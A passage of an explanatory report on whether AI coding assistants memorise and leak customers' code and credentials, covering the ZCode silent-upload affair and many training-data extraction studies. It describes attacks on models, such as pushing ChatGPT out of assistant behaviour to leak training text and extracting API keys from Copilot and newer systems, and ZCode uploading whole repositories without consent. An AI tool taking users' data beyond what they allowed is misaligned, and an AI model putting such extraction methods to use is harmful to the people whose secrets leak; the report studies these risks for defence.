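Even then, the provider keeps some metadata, which is information about a conversation other than its text. OpenAI and Anthropic both collect it from business customers, and Tom's Hardware found it hard to learn exactly what it includes. OpenAI says it uses metadata to understand how people use its services. Anthropic says it aggregates and anonymises usage data and does not train models on it. If the metadata is only the time and length of each request, an intruder could do almost nothing with it. File names, or the names of internal tools that an assistant connects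 to, would be more useful to an intruder mapping the payments firm's systems. Customers can't tell which of these they are sharing without a full list of what the companies collect.

### Z.ai and the uploaded repositories

Nvidia and Palantir knew what they were sending, but in September 2026, users of ZCode, a coding tool from the Chinese company Z.ai, found out that it had been packaging entire projects and trying to upload them without their knowledge. A developer who writes as ferstar (2026) published the allegation in *Inside ZCode* on 18 September, after finding a 313 MB encrypted archive on his computer. The archive contained a snapshot of a commercial project with 42,411 files. ZCode had tried to upload it 564 times, but it never left his machine. A much smaller snapshot, of a repository that was already public, did reach the server.

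Stan (2026) reports in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* that 86.6% of the archive came from the directories of Git, the program most developers use to track changes, rather than from the current code. Git keeps old versions of every file, so if the payments firm's developer had deleted the database password from the code a year ago, it would still be in the history, along with the names of internal servers. The old password would be harmless if the firm had also changed it on the database, but people often forget to do that.

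The developer could not open the archive because only Z.ai had the key. He also found two settings that seemed relevant, but neither stopped the uploads. According to DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026), one controlled only whether Z.ai could train on the data, and the other only whether its server indexed the snapshots. A user who had opted out of training could still have had a whole repository uploaded.

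Another user, the blogger Feng Ruohang, said he had seen at least three files uploaded. Huxiu's *智谱ZCode"静默上传代码"风波升级，企业发函追责* (2026) describes a formal letter to Z.ai from a company called Taiyuan Chengming Technology. The company alleged that ZCode had automatically uploaded archives of its projects, and that these might include database passwords and cloud credentials. It demanded that Z.ai say in writing by 10 October whether it had deleted the data and whether any of it had left China. These are one customer's allegations, and the company was only five months old at the time, but the developer's archive shows that ZCode did at least collect this sort of material.

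Z.ai apologised on the day the allegation appeared. It blamed a feature called Repo Wiki, which generates documentation for a project and had been on by default after launch. It said it destroyed the uploaded data as soon as the documentation was ready. Three days later it published ZCode's source code and said a new version had removed the feature and disabled the uploads. The developer who made the allegation confirmed that the upload code was gone. He also noticed that Z.ai had published the code without its development history, so outsiders couldn't see from it how the feature had developed.

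Two outside organisations checked the cloud storage. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology found no data in it, and the security company NSFOCUS confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the storage area and everything in it. These checks are decent evidence that the files are gone, but they can't show whether someone copied or decrypted them earlier. Z.ai says it did not use the data for training, but TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) noted that the full audit reports and any record of past access had not been disclosed.

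Nobody outside Z.ai can say whether any of this code was used to train a model, and there is no evidence that it was. Developers who used ZCode on private projects before the fix would be wise to replace any password in their Git history that still works, which protects them whether the code leaked from storage or from a model.

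## Why do models memorise some code and not the rest?

Unlike a stored copy, a model keeps only parts of its training data. It may repeat one file word for word and retain only general programming patterns from another. Researchers call retaining particular examples memorisation. Whether a model memorises a password depends mostly on how often the password appears in the training data, but also on the model's size and the kind of text around the password.

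### How a password gets into the weights

Suppose the payments firm's configuration file ends up in a training set. The model predicts the file one token at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Its penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is zero if that probability was one, and six bits if it was one in 64. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce these penalties.

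The word "password" and the equals sign after it add very little to the model's penalty, because they appear in the same place in thousands of other configuration files. If the password itself consists of 16 random letters and digits, the model can only guess, and the total penalty for those characters is about 95 bits. No general rule about programming would reduce that penalty, so training can lower it only by storing something specific to this password in the weights.

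Training on a password once usually adjusts the model's weights too little for the model to reproduce it, and training on millions of other files then moves the weights in other directions. If the same password appears in fifty files, all fifty push the weights the same way, and the model may eventually produce the whole string.

Researchers usually test for memorisation with a definition by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, quoted in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2025). The tester splits a passage from the training data in two and prompts the model with the first part. The second part is extractable if the model reproduces it exactly while always choosing the most probable next token.

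Carlini's group reported in 2022 that models memorise more when they are larger, when a passage occurs more often, and when the prompt is longer. The models they tested are long out of date, so the exact rates are only of historical interest, but later studies of code models have found the same three influences. Testers have a large advantage over an outsider, because the definition of memorisation assumes they already have the first part of the passage.

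### How much a model can hold

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much a model can memorise in total. The researchers trained small models, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), on random strings. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has memorised them. As the researchers added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

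At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. This is a large extrapolation from very small models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the measurement on another family of small models and got about 0.8 bits per parameter, which would lower the 8-billion-parameter model's capacity to 0.8 gigabytes. Both studies found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to model size.

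Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. If a model divided 3.6 gigabytes equally among that many tokens, each would get about 0.002 bits. A 500-token configuration file would get about one bit, but the password alone needs 95 bits. So a model can retain almost nothing specific from an average file that occurs only once.

But a model doesn't divide its capacity equally across its training data. The same 28.8 billion bits could store about 300 million random passwords if the model held nothing else. The estimate shows that a model can't keep most of its training data, but it might still keep the payments firm's password.

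Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated web text. With very small training sets, the models could complete every training passage exactly. With large ones, they completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, which suggests that the successes were good guesses. This is reassuring about typical English passages, but a rare memorised passage would hardly affect the average.

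*Understanding Secret Leakage Risks in Code LLMs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found such exceptions in OLMo-1B, a small general-purpose model with public training data. The researchers sampled 240,000 sequences from that data, and the model reproduced 847 of them exactly. Of these, 102 looked like passwords or keys made of random characters. A model can't produce a long random string by guessing, so it must have memorised these.

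Chen and colleagues attribute the memorisation of secrets, such as random keys, to the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. A random key looks to people like a series of unpredictable characters, but a tokeniser groups some of them together. For example, one tokeniser grouped the letters "cut" inside a random string. The researchers measured entropy, which is higher when the next item in a sequence is harder to predict. Secrets had 8.1 bits of entropy per token, compared with 11.2 for other text, although secrets had the higher entropy when measured by character. Earlier research had linked low token entropy to easier memorisation.

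This explanation is weaker than it looks, because the 102 secrets contain only 1,047 different tokens, and a set that small can't score above about ten bits, however random it is. Repetition may explain more, since a random key can still be common if hundreds of projects have copied it from the same tutorial. Chen and colleagues also measured memorisation only in OLMo-1B, and for models specialised in code they analysed only the tokenisers.

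Code models memorise real secrets. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, recovered 1,076 of them from five open models, including StarCoder2 and CodeLlama. They counted a secret as real if it still worked or they could find it in public code. The real secrets tended to consist of longer tokens than the secrets the models had made up, which fits the idea that tokenisation plays some part in memorisation.

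### Experiments on open code models

In an early study, *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) recovered 47% of their 1,000 test passages from CodeGen-Mono-16B, a model for completing Python code. They had chosen passages they knew to be easy, because each existed in several copies on GitHub and a smaller model in the same family had already completed it correctly from a longer prompt. The 47% therefore overstates the share of its training data that the model had memorised.

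Larger versions of the model reproduced more of the passages. The rate rose from 10% for the smallest version, with 350 million parameters, to 30% at about 2 billion, 38% at 6 billion and 47% at 16 billion.

The models also reproduced data more often than program logic. The smallest model reproduced 38% of the passages that mainly held data, such as tables of names and values, but only 6% of those that contained program logic. For the largest model, the figures were 69% and 44%. A model can learn the rules of program logic from other programs, but the contents of a table are mostly arbitrary. This matters for the payments firm because a configuration file consists almost entirely of names and values. The researchers also found some memorised API keys, although these were easy to find with a search engine.

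CodeGen learned from public code, which people copy freely. Customer data is more like the material companies use for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised collection. Salerno and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of StarCoder2 on 20,000 Java files, going through the files three times, and then tested 1,000 passages at each level of repetition. The models could complete some of these passages before fine-tuning, so the figures in brackets show how many percentage points fine-tuning added.

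| Occurrences in the fine-tuning files | StarCoder2-3B | StarCoder2-15B |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.9% (+2.5) | 7.5% (+5.2) |
| Two | 23.7% (+17.2) | 35.2% (+27.7) |
| Three | 45.1% (+32.9) | 54.4% (+41.7) |
| More than three | 63.1% (+36.8) | 60.9% (+30.9) |

One extra copy of a passage in the training data made a model almost five times as likely to reproduce it. Longer prompts also made reproduction more likely. For the most repeated passages, the largest model's reproduction rate rose from 61% with a 100-token prompt to 89% with a 250-token prompt.

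Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more prone to leaking fine-tuning data, but their figures support this only for passages that occurred more than three times. For rarer passages, which are the ones a single firm should worry about, fine-tuning increased leakage most in the largest model.

The fine-tuned 15-billion-parameter model reproduced 69% of the licence texts tested, 55% of the passages that held data, and 39% of the program logic. The data passages are the worrying ones. Licence texts are harmless, since companies publish them on purpose.

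Fine-tuning also made older material harder to extract. The largest model completed 45.5% of test passages from its original training data before fine-tuning and 15.5% afterwards. The rate fell from 76% to 12% for licence texts and from 81% to 29% for data passages, which still had the highest rate of any kind of content. The drop for licence texts may have been so large because the new files came with licences that StarCoder2's makers had excluded from the original training, so the model may have learned to continue a licence text differently.

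This forgetting may not be permanent. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can bring back privacy risks. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that further training on harmless facts can make a model leak more of what it had already memorised. The test used the email addresses of employees at Enron, the collapsed energy company.

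*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Spina, Russodivito and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who, unlike the usual tester, has no access to the training data. The researchers fine-tuned CodeT5+, a model with only 220 million parameters, on about 1.18 million Java methods, which are small named blocks of code, to write short descriptions of them. They then tried to reconstruct the code from descriptions alone. They got 47 perfect reconstructions with the original descriptions and seven with paraphrases, which are closer to what an outsider could write.

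They also checked 175 reconstructions by hand for the names of a project's own internal functions and classes. The names were right in 4.6% of cases with the original descriptions and 3.4% with the paraphrases. One was a class called ChangePasswordCriteria, which could give an intruder a hint about how a system handles passwords. But the description had mentioned "the change password criteria", so a programmer could have guessed the name without access to the model. Some of the closest matches were ordinary code, such as a check for whether a list contains a certain number. This kind of attack would probably recover very little from a model this small, though a larger one might have memorised more.

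### What models retain from later training

Developers first train a commercial assistant on an enormous collection of general text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then adjust it to people's preferences. A customer's thumbs-up, or a programmer's decision to accept a suggested line of code, is most obviously useful in the last stage.

A common way to use preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model to score answers as people would. The main model then writes answers to a set of prompts, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The main model learns from the scores, so it never has to predict the answers that people rated.

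In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) generated 6,554 Python examples and used them at different stages of training Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, to measure how much it memorised. They counted an example as memorised only if the model reproduced it almost exactly and a comparison model that hadn't trained on it did not. This excludes most lucky guesses, which other studies can mistake for memorisation.

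When the researchers fine-tuned the model directly on the examples, it memorised 17.6% of those they tested. When they used the examples to train the reward model instead, the main model memorised 0.9%. It memorised less than 0.5% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning, even after 70 passes through them. They also planted invented file paths that contained people's names. The directly fine-tuned model reproduced these paths in half of its completions, while the model trained through the reward model never did.

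These low rates depend on the reward model. Some developers skip it and train the main model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which is simpler. When Pappu and colleagues tried one such method on two of Google's Gemma models, the models memorised 18.2% and 19.5% of the examples, about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. Between 43% and 47% of the examples memorised in fine-tuning also remained after reinforcement learning.

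Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, give more reason for concern about these later stages. They studied two models with published training data, so that they could compare the output with the originals. OLMo 2, with 13 billion parameters, often produced questions and answers very close to those in its fine-tuning data. In one case it gave the same arithmetic problem and solution, but with different wrong answers in the multiple-choice list. A comparison of the exact wording would have missed this, and the researchers estimate that such comparisons find at most a tenth of the training data that a model reproduces.

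The other model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, repeated some of its reinforcement learning questions word for word. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving a problem, not directly for reciting the question. For some questions, the model's probability of producing them rose from about one in 100 billion to one in 100,000, which is still small. The extraction method relies on a degree of control that people have over open models but don't normally have over a commercial assistant.

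A close match is also more useful for some facts than for others. A password with one wrong character is useless, but an intruder would learn just as much from a paraphrase of the comment about the payments firm's login service.

### How far this applies to customers' conversations

None of these experiments used real customers' conversations, so they can give only a rough idea of what would happen to the payments firm's file. That depends on how often the file's contents appear in the training data, what the provider filters out, and which kind of training it uses.

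If the developer pastes the file once and the provider fine-tunes on it, the closest comparison is with passages that appeared only once in the data Salerno and colleagues studied. Fine-tuning raised the extraction rate for such passages by only about two to five percentage points, even with three passes through a small collection and a tester who knew the 100 tokens before the missing text. The risk should be lower for a provider with millions of conversations, which may train on each only once, although its model is also likely to be much larger than StarCoder2, which should increase the risk.

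Text that a developer writes once may occur more than once in the training data. Copilot may send the same few lines repeatedly as the developer works near them. If the provider saved each request as a separate training example, one afternoon could produce dozens of copies of any password in those lines.

Providers can delete duplicate files, but a line that occurs in many different files will still be repeated in the data. Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested two versions of Pythia, an open family of models, one trained on data with duplicate files and the other on data without them. The largest model of each version reproduced about the same share of test passages, 73% with the duplicates and 72% without. The comparison isn't perfect, because the version without duplicates went over its data more times.

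The payments firm's server name recurs across otherwise different files, and a filter for credentials may miss it. It is therefore the most likely of the three facts in the developer's file to end up in the weights.

If the provider uses the conversation only to train a reward model, probably almost none of it will reach the public assistant. If the provider trains the assistant directly on the answers people preferred, the risk could be about as high as with fine-tuning. The developer clicks the same thumbs-up button either way and cannot tell which method the provider uses.

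## What have researchers recovered from commercial assistants?

Researchers have recovered email addresses, passwords and API keys (credentials that one program uses to access another) from commercial assistants. But everything they confirmed was also public, mostly in code on GitHub. None of the studies traced a recovered item to a customer's private conversation.

The makers of these assistants keep their training data secret, so the results are harder to interpret than those for open models. Anyone can check whether a password produced by StarCoder2 appears in its published training files, but outsiders can only search the public internet for one produced by Copilot. If that search finds nothing, the model may have learned the password from a private source, learned it from a page that no longer exists, or made it up.

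### Four early tests

The companies have since replaced the models tested in 2023 and 2024. The tests still matter because later studies build on their methods and share their main weakness.

Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023), in *CodexLeaks*, looked for personal information in Codex, the OpenAI model behind GitHub Copilot at the time (not OpenAI's current coding assistant of the same name). They collected 2,560 short outputs and confirmed 43 leaks by finding the same information on GitHub and checking it by hand. Most were personal details such as dates of birth, email addresses and phone numbers. Only four counted as secrets, and one of the "passwords" in the paper appears to be a hash, a scrambled form that would not work on a login page. The researchers did not try to log in anywhere.

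In 30 of the 43 cases, the information belonged to someone other than the person in the request, often someone mentioned nearby in the same file. So a model can reveal information about people nobody asked about. It could also be a more convenient way to find personal information than a search engine. When the researchers searched GitHub directly for the text of their 43 successful requests and read the top results, they found personal information for only nine.

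The researchers reported their findings to both companies. GitHub acknowledged that users upload private material to its site and pointed to its procedure for removing that material, but did not address the leaks from Copilot's model. OpenAI had not replied by publication.

In the summer of 2023, Huang, Li and colleagues tried to extract 18 kinds of credentials, such as keys for cloud and payment services, from Copilot and Amazon's CodeWhisperer (*Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, 2024). Copilot made 8,127 suggestions, of which 2,702 were well formed, meaning they looked like genuine keys of the right kind. The researchers found 200 of these on GitHub. CodeWhisperer made 736 suggestions, including 129 well-formed keys, and the researchers found 18 of those on GitHub. Early the next year, they found GitHub matches for eight of about 445 well-formed keys from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and four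 of about 95 from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Of Copilot's 200 matches, 103 were the keys that belonged in the public files the researchers were working with. Having those files gave the researchers a large advantage that someone seeking the payments firm's password would lack, because the file containing the password is private. The other 97 keys came from elsewhere on GitHub, so a model can reveal a key to someone who doesn't have the original file, but that person can't choose whose key it is.

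Very little is known about how many of these keys still worked. For ethical reasons, Huang and colleagues tried only three kinds, all for sandboxes, where developers test payments without moving real money. Two keys worked, both of them examples from the public documentation of Stripe, a payments company. The researchers saw no need to warn anyone about them, so the paper contains no reply from the makers.

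Copilot users could switch on a setting that blocked suggestions matching public code. It cut the number of well-formed keys from 2,702 to 1,396, and the number of those with a match on GitHub from 200 to roughly 70, which is a useful reduction. The paper concludes that the number of memorised keys fell only slightly, but it bases this on the percentage of well-formed keys with a match, which fell from about 7% to about 5%. The setting can't block a password that has only ever appeared in a private conversation, because it checks suggestions against public code.

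In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried to extract any training text they could from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model seemed to repeat almost none in ordinary use, but when the researchers found a way to make it stop behaving like a chat assistant, it produced training data 150 times as often. They spent $200 on usage fees and recovered more than ten thousand training examples, which they confirmed against nine terabytes of public web text. They estimated that they could extract over ten times as much with a larger budget.

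OpenAI had trained the model to act as a helpful assistant, which hid the memorised text without removing it. So a low leak rate in normal conversation is not good evidence that a model has memorised little. The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. Their method did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

In the last of the early tests, Cheng, Sun and colleagues reported extracting 54 real email addresses and 314 physical addresses from Copilot (*Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools*, 2024, accepted at AAAI 2025). Copilot first produced 2,704 GitHub usernames, of which 2,173 existed. The researchers could look up email addresses for 712 of these users through GitHub, and Copilot got 54 of them right (7.6%).

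The researchers checked the "physical addresses" Copilot gave against the location on each user's GitHub profile, where people write whatever they like, typically a city or a country. Of the 1,109 users who gave a location, Copilot matched 100 exactly. Another 214 counted as matches because one answer contained the other, so "Germany" would presumably have matched "Berlin, Germany". These matches are much less useful for finding someone's home than the term "physical addresses" suggests.

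### Real secrets and invented ones

After the words "password =", a model writes something that looks like a password, whether or not it has memorized one. A model trained on thousands of keys from the same service has learned how they begin, how long they are and which characters they use. It can then write a new key that fits the pattern but has never existed, so nobody can tell whether a key it writes is real just by looking at it.

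Of Copilot's 2,702 well-formed keys, 2,502 had no match on GitHub. Some of these may have been real, because developers delete code and GitHub's search doesn't cover old versions of files. Huang and colleagues therefore treat their 200 matches as a minimum. Copilot probably invented most of the unmatched keys, but outsiders can't determine how many.

When a long random key that a model produces also appears on GitHub, the model very likely learned it from somewhere. Even if a billion real keys of 16 random letters and digits were in use, a key invented at random would match one of them about once in 50 billion billion attempts. A match doesn't show that the key works, since people also publish expired keys and examples.

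Matching email addresses, usernames and locations are much weaker evidence, because a model can guess them. GitHub had more than 100 million accounts by 2024, so a plausible invented username will often belong to someone. In the partly masked example that Cheng and colleagues print, the email address's domain name is the person's username, so anyone who knew the username could have guessed most of the address. A person's name can also hint at their country.

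Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often correct guesses are mistaken for memorised text. They tested OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages from its training data and on similar passages that were not in that data. The model predicted the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the unseen ones, so about a quarter of its correct answers on the training passages were probably guesses.

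They argue that a claim of extraction needs this kind of comparison. The results for Copilot's email addresses don't include one, so we can't tell how many of the 54 correct answers came from memorization and how many from guessing. The results for locations are even more doubtful. Random keys hardly have this problem because they are so hard to guess.

### Tests on newer models

Since the early tests, model makers have trained newer models to refuse more requests for private information, which should reduce leaks. But more customer data can now reach the models, because GitHub trains by default on individual Copilot users' interaction data. A 2023 test of Copilot can't show how much of that data a current model has memorised.

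*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that people could still extract training text from commercial models despite refusals and other safeguards. The text in this case came from published books.

In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for personal information and secrets in three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS) and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek (V3 and R1). None was its maker's newest model when the paper appeared in May. The researchers sent each model 6,000 requests. On average, the OpenAI models refused 39% of them and the DeepSeek models refused 31%.

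For the average OpenAI model, about 300 items passed an automatic plausibility check and had a suitable match on GitHub, but only 106 passed a review by two of the researchers. For the average DeepSeek model, the figures were 195 and 80. The researchers rejected items that were documentation, test data or deliberately fictitious examples. A string can be public without being anybody's real data, so studies that only search for matches may overstate how much real data they recovered.

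The confirmed items included about 13 passwords and eight secret keys per OpenAI model, and about six of each per DeepSeek model. The paper does not report whether any of these passwords or keys worked. The researchers say they can't tell how many of the unconfirmed items the models had memorised and how many they invented.

They also ran the older method from *CodexLeaks* on the newer models. About 1.6% of responses revealed identifying information, such as an email address, compared with 2.8% in the original test of Codex. The rates for secrets were almost the same, at 0.61% for the newer models and 0.64% for Codex. The two papers divide personal information into slightly different categories, so the comparison is rough. Still, three years of model development and more frequent refusals seem to have made surprisingly little difference to how often responses reveal secrets.

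### The September 2026 study of API keys

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report two experiments in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*. In the first, they trained three small open models on their own API keys and tried to recover the keys. In the second, they looked for keys in systems that other companies had trained.

The first experiment used 500 keys, 100 for each of five services. The researchers used only the text a model produced, which is all a customer of a commercial assistant normally sees. Averaged over the five services, they recovered between 35 and 49 of every 100 keys, depending on the model. The better of two existing methods recovered between 28 and 44. The paper reports an improvement of up to 57.1% in its introduction but up to 25.0% in its conclusion, and the lower figure agrees with these averages.

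The researchers knew which keys each model had trained on, so they could tell real keys from invented ones. Most of the well-formed keys they obtained were invented. About 24% of the Google keys were real, compared with about 2% of the OpenAI keys. An attacker with fifty plausible OpenAI keys might have one real key among them and wouldn't know which one it was.

This is good evidence that someone can recover a key from a model's weights by looking only at its output, but it doesn't show which keys a commercial model contains. The small models were trained on small collections of code in which every example contained a key, so they were far more likely to memorise one than a model that saw a single developer's file among millions.

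In the second experiment, the researchers sent the same request to three deployed systems and published six partly masked keys. Three came from Qwen3-27B, one from GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Claude Haiku 4.5. Five were for DeepSeek's service and one was for Google's. The researchers found a public copy of every key on GitHub, and for ethical reasons they didn't test whether any worked.

The public copies make it very unlikely that the models invented the keys. Some keys could still be examples or placeholders that never gave access to anything. Training data is the most natural source of the keys, but that is an inference, because the paper doesn't say when the public copies appeared or whether any of the systems could search the web during the test. If one could, it might have found the key on GitHub then, much as Microsoft's Copilot found cached repositories.

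The paper also doesn't report how many requests it took to get the six keys, or how many invented keys the systems produced along with them. The second experiment therefore supports the claim that recent commercial systems sometimes output keys that are on GitHub, but doesn't show how often. The recovery rates from the first experiment shouldn't be applied to Claude or GPT-Codex. The researchers write that they disclosed their examples responsibly, but report no reply from the systems' makers.

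### Where the recovered data came from

The table shows what each study found in commercial products and finished models from other makers. It leaves out the keys that Zhao and colleagues themselves trained into models.

| Study | Tested | Sought | Candidates | Confirmed in a public source | Still worked | Maker's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Codex, then behind Copilot | Personal data and secrets | 2,560 outputs | 43 leaks, on GitHub | Not tried | GitHub pointed to its removal procedure. OpenAI had not replied. |
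| Huang and colleagues | Copilot and CodeWhisperer | Credentials | 2,702 and 129 well-formed keys | 200 and 18, on GitHub | Two sandbox keys, both documentation examples | None, as the researchers saw no need to notify the makers |
| Nasr and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Any training text | $200 worth of output | Over 10,000 examples, in public web data | Does not apply | OpenAI had 90 days' notice. |
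| Cheng and colleagues | Copilot | Emails and locations | 2,173 real usernames | 54 emails and 314 locations, in GitHub user data | Does not apply | None reported |
| Ge and colleagues | Three OpenAI and two DeepSeek models | Personal data and secrets | About 3,600 and 4,100 answers per model | 106 and 80 per model, on GitHub | Not reported | None reported |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-27B, GPT-Codex 5.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 | API keys | Not reported | Six keys, on GitHub | Not tried | None reported |

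None of these studies traced any recovered data to a private customer interaction. Every confirmed item had a copy in public code, in GitHub's user data or on the public web. Many of the owners surely didn't mean to publish their passwords, and a model that has memorised a password may still repeat it after its owner deletes the page. But this differs from an assistant learning a password in one customer's conversation and revealing it to someone else.

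The studies could not have found such a leak, because they confirmed items by looking for public copies. If Copilot had learned the payments firm's database password from the developer's file and shown it to a researcher, the researcher would have searched GitHub and found no match. The password would then have been grouped with the other unmatched strings, most of them probably invented. Only the firm, or a provider checking its own training data, could have recognised it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that such leaks don't happen.

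Niu and colleagues argue that a model that leaks information from public code is likely to leak private code too. They are right that training works the same way on both. But a model can only leak private code that its maker has trained on, and business contracts usually rule that out. Keys in public code also get copied from project to project, while a customer's password may appear in a single conversation. I expect private code to leak less often, though no one has published a figure for how much less.

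It's also unclear how much private code the tested models were trained on. *CodexLeaks* describes Codex's training data as public GitHub repositories, but says elsewhere that Copilot and similar models were also trained on private user code, citing GitHub's policy on collecting usage data. The researchers had no private code to compare with the outputs. Zhao and colleagues mention private code and prompts as another possible source of secrets, and cite a user's complaint about ZCode's uploads. That possibility is worth investigating, but all six of their keys were on GitHub.

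The researchers also looked mainly for things that are easy to recognise, such as keys, email addresses and dates of birth. A researcher can search for a key character by character. The comment about the payments firm's login service has no fixed format, so none of these tests would have found it, even if it had been public.

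## Can a model know a system without quoting its code?

Models can do this with public code. Some have rewritten a function from their training data as quite different code that did the same job, and others have named the faulty file in a well-known project without being shown the project. But these tests did not include any company's private code.

Most extraction studies count only output that matches the training data word for word, or nearly so. That is the right test for a password, but an intruder at the payments firm would also want to know which services share a database and what the developers call them. A model could state these facts in different words from the training data, and the test would miss them.

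### Different code that does the same job

Two programmers can write the same rule so differently that hardly a line matches. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, therefore looked for functional memorisation, which means reproducing what a piece of training code does without reproducing its text. They counted a function, a small named block of code, if it met three conditions:

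1. The model writes a version that behaves like the original.
2. The text of that version differs from the original.
3. A comparison model that has not trained on the function fails to match its behaviour.

To compare behaviour, an AI coding agent ran both versions on about ten different inputs and recorded everything they did, including the values they returned, the errors they raised and the files they wrote. The two versions had to agree on at least 80% of the inputs. To compare text, the researchers used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short runs of words two texts share. They treated two texts as different if they scored below 0.75, so an edited copy could sometimes pass as new code.

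The third condition separates memory from ordinary skill, because any competent programmer's function for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit will behave like everyone else's. The researchers compared the models with copies saved before the training stage that included the functions. One of these earlier copies already matched the behaviour of 6.3% of the functions written in C, so those matches did not count.

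The researchers tested four open models on functions in five programming languages, taking up to 5,000 from each collection of public training data. They chose functions whose logic an owner might reasonably want to protect, such as business rules. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 had functionally memorised between 1.0% and 3.4% of them, depending on the collection. The 7-billion-parameter version had memorised 0.7% to 2.8%, and two older models, StarCoder and CrystalCoder, had memorised 0.3% to 0.5%.

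Near word-for-word memorisation, measured against the same earlier copies, affected 0.3% to 1.0% of functions. The two kinds of memorisation hardly overlapped. In the largest model, a text comparison missed 92% of the functions whose behaviour the model had reproduced. Two thirds of the functions it flagged behaved differently from the original, for instance because the model had copied the standard lines but got the logic wrong.

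In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The largest model wrote a version that looked very different (its BLEU score was 0.26) but gave the same results on 80% of the inputs. The earlier copy of the model matched on none of them. A programmer couldn't work out such values from the function's name, so the model had almost certainly learned them in training.

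Other cases are less clear, because the later training stage included a great deal of other code, which may have made the model a better programmer in general. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that this improvement could explain some of what they counted as memory. They also gave each model the function's opening line and some of the code before it, which an outsider would not have for private code.

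Repetition seems to matter here too, even when the wording differs. For each Python function that the largest model reproduced only in behaviour, the training data contained an average of 83 pieces of code with closely similar meaning but different text. For functions it did not reproduce, the average was 14. If forty of the payments firm's services check logins in slightly different ways, deleting duplicate files would leave all forty in the training data, and a model might still learn the common rule. It is much less likely to learn a rule that appears in only one file at one firm.

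### Passages that are nearly right

A model can also come close to the original text and still fail an exact test. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026), Chen and Shokri gave Pythia-6.9B, an open model, the beginnings of 7,000 passages from its training data. They checked whether each of the last ten tokens was the model's first choice, given the correct text up to that point. All ten tokens were the model's first choice in 10.5% of the passages. They call the other 89.5% partially memorised.

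That label is too generous because it covers passages where the model got half of the tokens wrong, and any decent language model can guess several tokens of an ordinary sentence it has never seen. The 19% figure for passages with only one or two wrong tokens is more telling. Although some of these will also be good guesses, such passages are nearly twice as common as perfect ones, and an exact test would ignore all of them.

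The model did better on code than on most other text. It got more than 40% of the GitHub passages entirely right. On average, it got about three in ten tokens wrong in the GitHub passages, compared with about five in ten in ordinary prose.

Chen and Shokri also tried to correct the wrong tokens. They recovered roughly 10% of the GitHub passages that had one wrong token and about 1% of those that had two. Their method needs more than a model's output text, and they started with over 100 tokens of the original passage. So a password that a model had nearly memorised would usually stay safe.

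### What models know about famous projects

The best evidence on whether a model knows a whole code base comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. One of them is Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. A model normally gets a bug report and the project's code, and has to write a fix that passes a set of tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of these tasks that engineers checked by hand.

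*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested whether ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could identify which file needed to change to fix a bug without seeing the code. The models were given only the project's name and the bug report. The projects had more than 700 Python files on average, yet the models named a correct file for 60% to 76% of the tasks, with OpenAI's o3 doing best.

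Some bug reports give the answer away by mentioning a file. On the rest, o3 still got 70% right. But it did worse on newer reports from the same projects, which suggests that it remembered particular bugs as well as the projects' general layout.

For comparison, the researchers used bug reports from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and PyTorch, and the best models got only about 55% right. On 75 tasks from projects in another language, C#, no model got more than 36%. The gap in scores between the benchmark and the other projects is good evidence that the models relied on memory. But the models had very likely trained on NumPy and PyTorch too, so the 55% doesn't show how well a model would guess about a project it had never seen.

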